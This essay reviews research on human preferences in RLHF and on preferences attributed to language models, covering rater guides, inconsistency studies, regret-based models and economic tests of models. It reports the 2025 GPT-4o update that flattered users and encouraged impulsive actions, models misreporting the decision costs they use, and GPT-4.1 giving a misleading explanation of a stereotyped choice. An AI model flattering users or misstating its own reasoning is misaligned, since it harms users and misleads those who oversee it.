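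The definition of a stated preference fits better, because the rater is answering a question. The question depends on the labelling guide. Under the guide that Ouyang and colleagues published, raters judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. Raters should prefer a less truthful or harmless answer only if it is much more helpful, the loss of truthfulness or harmlessness is slight, and the subject isn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that raters consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task.

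Only that last suggestion calls for a preference in the ordinary sense. Under the rest of the guide, raters judge how well an answer meets a standard, which they can do without wanting the answer, just as a vegetarian can judge a steak competition. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and argue that most comparisons behind reward models are of this type.

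A rater may also be guessing what the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A rater who wants to keep the work therefore has reason to choose as the researchers would, even when she disagrees. The researchers also told raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who followed both instructions could pick the more helpful answer in the first stage and the safer one in the second without any change in her own preferences.

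Other raters try to teach the system they are rating. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to instil a norm they approved of. Such a rater is more like a voter than a shopper, because she is choosing a rule that will mostly affect other people.

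Raters' choices can also differ from their idealised preferences because they make mistakes. A rater who doesn't know who is president of South Africa might choose the answer that wrongly names Jacob Zuma because it is shorter, but she would choose the other one if she knew the facts. Developers can reduce such errors by giving raters time to check facts.

A typical dataset does not show whether raters chose the answer they would rather receive or the one that better meets the guide, because it records only which answer won. A developer could learn more by asking some raters both questions and counting how often the replies differ. For many purposes, a developer needs the judgment of quality. A company that wants its chatbot to give accurate medical information, for example, has little reason to ask which answer raters would enjoy reading. But a reward model trained on such judgments reflects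 how a group of people applied a standard, and calling that "human preferences" leaves out whoever wrote the standard.

### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

Developers also collect ratings from people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

| | Paid rater | User in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Whose request is it? | Usually someone else's | Her own |
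| Does she receive the answer? | No | Yes |
| Who sets the criteria? | The developer | She does |
| When does she rate? | Whenever the task requires it | When she feels like it |

A user's rating is closer to a preference in the everyday sense. She knows what she was asking for, and nobody has told her what to value. But she rates the answer soon after reading it, usually before she has acted on any advice in it. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

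In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One of the update's several changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

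OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small share of users given the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model. None of the tests that could stop a release specifically measured flattery.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore agreed with their responses in the trial, and OpenAI later concluded that both had been misleading. If stated and revealed preferences both measure people's reactions in the moment, their agreement is weak evidence of what people would want on reflection. A flattering answer pleases people when they read it, and any harm from following it comes later. The tempting social media feed also scores well when its harms aren't counted.

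The case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI was describing its own mistake and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Withdrawing the model also relied on a judgment that flattery is bad for users, though some of them had presumably enjoyed it.

### Raters who contradict themselves

If ratings reflect settled preferences, someone who sees the same answer twice should rate it about the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repetitions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' answers in conversations on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

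| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 36% |

One participant typed "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and 15, on separate occasions, to the same accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache.

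Not all the gaps are contradictions, however. Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, so participants may have been scoring a real difference in the other 71. An appendix gives a much larger count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933. That count probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which we would hope people score differently.

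The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One of these pairs consists of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the first request 100 and the second 0. The average score was 15 points higher for the first request, perhaps because its wording sounded more alarming or because annotators thought the request was for something worse. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

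To find out why people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as failures to read or understand the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the 14 cases of constructed preference, a participant gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

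These proportions are weak evidence about raters in general, because the 44 cases include only people who had already contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, and if not, they usually called the inconsistency a non-attitude. Their finding that all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes is therefore close to what they had assumed. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

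Scores can also change without changing which answer a person prefers. Suppose a participant scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, and 50 and 30 on Friday when she is in a worse mood. Each score has fallen by 30 points, but she prefers the same answer both times. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so this kind of drift would not harm them. Repeating pairwise choices would be more informative, but in most comparison datasets the same person rarely answers the same question twice.

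Even real non-attitudes would do limited damage if the raters who had them answered at random. Suppose 80% of raters pick answer A nine times in ten and the others click at random. A then wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of comparisons. The gap between the scores falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still comes first, because random clicks move a win rate toward 50% and cannot move it past that point.

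Ghafouri and colleagues therefore put more weight on evidence that inconsistent annotators' scores differ systematically from those of consistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme compared with random selections of the same annotator's scores. The half of annotators with less variation scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. They report that removing the high-variation annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

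This measure does not use repeated items. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about a chief executive's degree and 95 to a request for a child's home address will have widely spread scores on privacy, but she may be distinguishing well between the requests. Random answering could also produce a directional difference, because someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50 and will look permissive if attentive annotators score most of the prompts above that.

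The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, using only the low-variation half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the high-variation half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The changes in both simulations suggest that the verdict on some prompts was close and that small panels are unstable regardless of which annotators are on them. The researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether doing so would improve one.

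Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. Inattention may explain some of the results, but they report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Another objection is that developers could add parameters for unreliable raters and ambiguous items to the Bradley–Terry model. They accept this, and agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable. But they object that such a model doesn't distinguish answers that reflect no preference at all, which developers should discard, from answers that depend on the wording, for which developers should rewrite the question.

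They estimate the cost of checking in response to the objection that it is too expensive. If five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That seems cheap for measuring how often raters agree with themselves. It would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because each would pass by applying their own meaning consistently.

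### Outcomes or decisions

Even a perfectly consistent rater may not judge what the reward model assumes she judges. When raters compare clips of a system acting over time, as they did in 2017 with video games and simulated robots, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip in which the system collects more reward. The computer scientist W. Bradley Knox and his colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that raters instead judge how good the system's decisions were.

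In a game like the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The goal is five moves away. In clip A, the car makes three moves towards the goal. In clip B, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points within the clip | −3 | −1 |
| Best total still possible, including the clip | 45 | 41 |
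| Points lost through bad decisions | 0 | 4 |

The first row gives the partial return, and the last row gives the regret. With the usual logistic noise, raters who judge by partial return will pick B 88% of the time, while raters who judge by regret will pick A 98% of the time. The second prediction seems much more plausible for raters who can see where the goal is.

Luck can also make a bad decision turn out well. Suppose a lottery ticket costs £2 and has a 1% chance of winning £100. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a better outcome than a clip of someone keeping the money, but buying the ticket was the worse decision because it loses £1 on average. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider an intermediate model, in which raters take into account the position reached at the end of the clip but still give credit for luck.

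Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's comparisons better than partial return did, and that systems trained on this assumption tended to perform better. A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if raters judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return. In the example, the developer would conclude that a move towards the goal is worth 0 and a move away costs 1 or 2 points, depending on whether it collects a coin. These numbers come from the formula

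reward for the move + best total possible afterwards − best total possible before

This is potential shaping again, where h is the best total still possible from each position. If someone moves the goal, a car that follows the learned numbers will still go to the old place.

Comparisons based on partial return also leave more of the reward undetermined than comparisons based on regret. Suppose we add 2 points to every move. Comparisons between clips of equal length that stop short of the goal stay the same, but each move now earns a point, so the car does best to drive around forever. Raters who judged the car's decisions would reveal the difference, because they would count wandering as good under the new reward and bad under the old one. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based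 on partial return may not, even if they are unlimited.

For a single chatbot answer, the models of how raters choose are largely the same, because nothing follows the answer that a rater could take into account. They differ again over long conversations or when a system carries out a task in many steps. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* acknowledges that regret doesn't describe everyone's choices either.

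Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried changing the raters to fit the model. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret while people compared clips. In another, they trained people to judge by one of these standards. Both methods brought the comparisons close to the intended model. Displaying the numbers has no practical use, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training can work without knowing the reward, but when people applied it to a new task, their comparisons moved no closer to one of the models, perhaps because the procedure tired them. In a third experiment, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, which had a significant effect in some settings and for some models.

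Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is fair for a game in which the researchers set the points. With a real rater, whose goals nobody knows, it would be harder to tell whether training had helped her express a preference or replaced it with a rule.

### Beliefs about the system

A judgment about a decision also depends on what the rater expects to happen next. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives well may prefer the cliff road, while a rater who wants the same things but thinks it drives badly may prefer the inland road. As with the woman and her umbrella, we cannot separate belief from desire by looking at the choice alone. A reward model would treat the second rater's belief about the car's driving as a preference for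 longer roads.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether such beliefs matter. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

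Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers counted only answers given with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for hesitant raters. The crash may also have made people more nervous about driving in general, although their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car.

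Raters who assume that an agent acts perfectly can produce a system that attempts things it cannot do, though the assumption seems natural. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters and a simple agent in a grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they thought it was perfect. When none of its moves were random, it scored 7.9 if they knew this and 3.5 if they thought half were. Accurate beliefs did not always lead to higher scores, however. When 10% of its moves were random, the agent scored 1.5 with raters who knew this and 3.1 with raters who thought it was perfect.

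Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the current system does. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate raters, for example by hiding the system's failures.

### Preferences as the target

Better instructions and better-informed raters would make comparisons a more accurate measure of preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the preferences of users, or of humanity as a whole, are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons as situations require. Someone may prefer one job to another because she values her family's security, and her preference may change with her circumstances even if her values do not. A ranking of jobs leaves out her reasons, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation.

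Preferences also change without people learning anything. An addictive product may make people want more of it. A system that aims to satisfy whatever its user wants now could succeed by making her want things that are easy to provide. To rule this out, a developer has to say which changes are acceptable, and no ranking of options contains that information. A single score also can't represent someone who finds two options incomparable, as with the pyramids and the pandas.

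Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good assistant, in their account, admits when it is unsure what a user wants, helps her think through a hard choice without making it for her, respects the values behind her requests, and refuses to harm others on her behalf. They add that developers already do something like this under another name, because raters who apply a guide judge answers against a standard.

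The proposal would change whom developers ask. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should reproduce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgments about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who are also likely to know more about it.

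There is still a good case for using preference data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward can work well for limited tasks, such as planning a trip or helping with mathematics homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Ghafouri and colleagues think that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many, and raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The comparisons must have contained information that carried over to new prompts and new people, even if they didn't reflect anyone's deepest values. However, the new raters were following the same developer's guide.

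Standards don't avoid the measurement problem either. Developers learn what a good assistant would do in a given case by asking people, who may be careless, lack a view or understand "harmless" in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to written principles and judgments of harm for this reason. Developers can also end up using a standard to overrule users. An agreed ideal of a good assistant might exclude flattery, but some people want encouragement more than criticism, and they aren't obviously wrong about their own needs.

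Smart and colleagues tried to measure how far the field has taken up such criticisms. They coded 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. But they found the papers by following citations of four well-known works, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues. These works mostly concern learning from preferences, so the sample would contain many papers about preferences whatever the rest of the field was doing. The sample also stops in 2024. The coders agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thick", meaning that it described them in their social setting, or "thin".

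In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Knox and colleagues develop an alternative called thick models of value. These would record why someone wants something and how her values support one another, and would separate lasting values from impulses, addictions and social pressure. An assistant asked for health advice, for example, might work out that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues argue that economists who try to correct preferences for error already rely on ideas of this kind, because a ranking doesn't show what counts as an error. They also criticise writing values down as plain text and leaving a language model to interpret them, since vague principles give little guidance in new cases.

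They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It needs richer data than a reward model does, because an assistant would have to learn a person's reasons as well as her choices. Reasons are at least as hard to observe as choices, and people can make up a reason while answering, just as they can make up a preference. The assistant would still need to check its account of her values against what she says and does.

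## Preferences attributed to language models, since 2023

Researchers also apply the terms "stated preference" and "revealed preference" to language models. A model's stated preference is its answer to an abstract question about values, such as whether people should earn in proportion to what they contribute. Its revealed preference is the option it picks in a described situation. Economists, however, infer revealed preferences from actual choices, such as purchases. By their definitions, both kinds of answer would count as stated preferences, because the situations are hypothetical and the model does not receive what it picks.

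### Budgets for a chatbot

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first GARP test on a language model. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT and is now several generations old. The researchers told it to act as a human decision maker and gave it 25 tasks. In each task, it had to spend 100 points on two goods at new prices. They repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, and gave the same kinds of task to 347 Americans. The table shows average scores on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 is the best possible score.

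| Goods | People | GPT | GPT, prices restated | GPT, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. GPT scored higher than the human participants when the prompt gave prices as units per point. When the prompt gave the same prices as points per unit, or listed 11 bundles to choose from, GPT's scores fell sharply. People's scores also fell in some tasks, but by less.

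The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT's choices raise another doubt. The weights on the two goods were almost equal in all four cases (0.50 or 0.51), and the curvature was similar each time. People's weights ranged from 0.51 for money today to 0.74 for their own payment over a stranger's. Dividing the points in proportion to the numbers in the question would produce estimates much like GPT's. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, this rule puts 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. Someone with no views about food who followed it would still maximise √meat + √tomatoes and never violate GARP. The estimates do not prove that GPT followed the rule, and the rule alone would not explain why its choices became inconsistent in the other formats. Chen and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar formats the model falls back on phrases common in its training text,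 such as an equal split.

Tests of later models have had mixed results, according to a summary by Andrews. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but considerably fewer in models that write out reasoning before answering. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Wen (2025) found that assigning a model a specialist role, such as economist, made it much less likely to satisfy GARP.

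Andrews recommends testing for consistency within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. He also proposes penalising inconsistency during training. A model trained this way could pass the test with any utility function, and Andrews stresses that the function might be terrible.

### Costs a model reports and costs its choices imply

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested newer models on medical decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked each model to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked how probable the illness was. They needed both answers to separate a model's probability estimate from the weight it gives to each kind of error. They used a logit model to estimate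 the weights that best fitted the choices.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the illness has probability p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 5p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to rule the illness out when p is below 10%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use, then checked how often each model's decisions matched the best policy under each set of costs.

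| Model | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers estimated them from the same choices the costs were meant to match. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time, which any very low cost of deferring would match. Even so, the reported costs predicted the models' choices poorly. All the models tended to overstate the weight they gave to missed illnesses.

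The last column comes from a prompt that included the probability the model had given earlier. This added no information about the patient, yet the model deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve with true probabilities if its costs stayed the same, but the predictions correlated slightly negatively with the actual improvements (−0.26). The fitted costs therefore describe how a model responds to a particular prompt, and may not carry over to another.

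Telling a model which costs to use worked better, though not reliably. The models' choices usually moved in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Principles and scenarios

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured the gap between the principles a model endorses and the options it picks. They wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases and a set of scenarios for each. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but picks the matching option in half the scenarios, the gap is 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By topic, GPT-4.1's gap ranged from 0.203 for fairness to 0.617 for reciprocity. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general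 questions.

Some of these gaps are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from its principle, although someone who accepts one death to prevent five can consistently refuse two.

Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. GPT-4.1 answered yes. When told that it was Peter, it picked the more attractive partner, and when told that it was Kate, it picked the richer one. Its explanation of Kate's choice mentioned compatibility but not her sex, which was the only thing the researchers had changed. This is good evidence of a stereotype and a misleading explanation, but not that the model broke a principle of its own, because the general question was about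 what people are like.

Gu and colleagues also use a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. But they calculated both measures from the same answer frequencies, which cannot show what happened inside either model.

### Letting a model decline to choose

Gu and colleagues made models choose between two answers each time, so a model with no view still had to pick one or break the instructions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of also allowing the answers "equal preference" and "depends". They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and ranked the values by how often each won. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1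 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher for many models |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers to the abstract comparisons raised the correlation between stated and revealed rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, so the stated ranking used only comparisons in which the model chose one value over the other. Converse's survey respondents were similarly more consistent on subjects they had raised themselves.

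Some of the gap that earlier researchers found may therefore come from forcing models to answer. Gu and colleagues used a forced format, and nobody has shown how large their gap would be if neutral answers were allowed. The 0.7 figure excludes every comparison in which the model did not choose between the options, so it is not the true level of agreement either.

The near-zero correlations are also only weak evidence that models' choices don't depend on their values, because some models stayed neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. If a model is neutral in 95% of them, only 150 choices remain from which to rank 16 values, and those choices may not be typical. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping neutral answers affects their results, and recommend that future methods model neutrality explicitly.

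"Equal preference" expresses indifference, while "depends" may mark a gap in the model's ranking. Alternatively, its developer may have trained the model to avoid taking sides. Gu and colleagues suspect that Claude was trained this way, though it did choose in the scenarios.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further from it.

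### Models as survey respondents

Market researchers ask models to reply as customers of a certain age and income, hoping to learn what real customers prefer without paying a panel. In an early test, *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) found that the resulting estimates of what people would pay were sometimes comparable to those from human studies, but often inaccurate.

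Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger compared models with people who had real money at stake. According to Market Business News, their participants bid for one of four products under a random-price procedure like that of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT models value the same products while simulating people with matching characteristics. On average, the models' valuations were about 86% higher than people's for a chocolate product, 3% higher for a glass bottle, and lower for earplugs. Even for the bottle, the models' valuations were distributed differently from people's, so a seller who relied on them would have chosen a different price.

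The excess for chocolate looks like hypothetical bias, but the comparison can't establish that. A model that perfectly imitated people's answers to hypothetical questions would copy their exaggeration too. To separate imitation from error, researchers would also need to ask people the question without real stakes. The earplug results show that a single correction for exaggeration would not work. Some of the prompts also mentioned a price range that the human participants had not seen. Removing the range changed the valuations considerably but did not consistently bring them closer to people's.

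Favourable results often come from comparing models' answers with people's survey answers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) converts a model's written replies into ratings according to their meaning. According to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026), this method reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, based on 57 surveys with 9,300 respondents. The respondents rated how likely they were to buy personal-care products, but nobody checked whether they bought them.

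Simulated customers can also mislead even when their average answers are right. etailment's *Fünf Einkäufer aus dem Chatbot* describes a 2024 study in which James Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with a large American election survey. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied much less than people's. About 48% of the statistical relationships they checked differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that GPT's choices hardly changed when they told it to act as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate. They took this as a reassuring sign that the model treated groups alike, but it would be useless to a market researcher who wants to know how those groups differ.

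Bisbee and colleagues also got different results from the same prompt in different months. More recent samples can be more consistent without being more accurate. Steffen Jahn and colleagues generated 21 sets of answers about plant-based meat with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and surveyed people in three weekly waves. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing one another, but less good at reproducing people's answers. A company that gets the same answer when it repeats a simulated survey has therefore learned little about its customers.

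*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used language models to predict how much money people would want in return for giving up various goods. Adding details about the people beyond demographics such as age and sex made the predictions significantly more accurate, while changing the prompts made little difference. Those details have to come from real people, so the method supplements human surveys rather than replacing them.

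### What a mental preference would require

Yamin and colleagues note that their method describes behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it, and the same is true of the other tests here. To show that a model has preferences in the mental sense, researchers would need evidence of a lasting internal state that moves it towards some options over others. A functionalist would accept such a state as a preference. Others would also want to know whether the model feels anything, which its choices alone cannot show.

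Researchers can test the functionalist's claim by checking whether a model's ranking stays the same when the wording or format changes, a test that GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices failed. They can also check whether the ranking carries over from questionnaires to tasks in which the model's actions have consequences, such as spending a budget it will need later.

Researchers can also examine and alter the inside of a model far more easily than a human brain. If they found an internal pattern that matched how a model ranks options, they could strengthen or weaken it. If the pattern represented a preference, the model's choices, answers to abstract questions and explanations should all change together. If only the choices changed, the pattern might be just a habit of picking certain words.

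A preference found in a model's answers may belong to the role it was asked to play rather than to the model itself. Chen and colleagues told their model to act as a human decision maker, Gu and colleagues told theirs that it was Peter or Kate, and market researchers ask models to answer as a shopper would. A novelist can likewise work out what a character would order without wanting to eat it. If a ranking disappears when the role changes, it probably belongs to the character. A ranking that persists across roles is more likely to be the model's own, but it might persist only because the model learned a common pattern from its training text. Functionalists would have to decide whether such a pattern counts as a preference.
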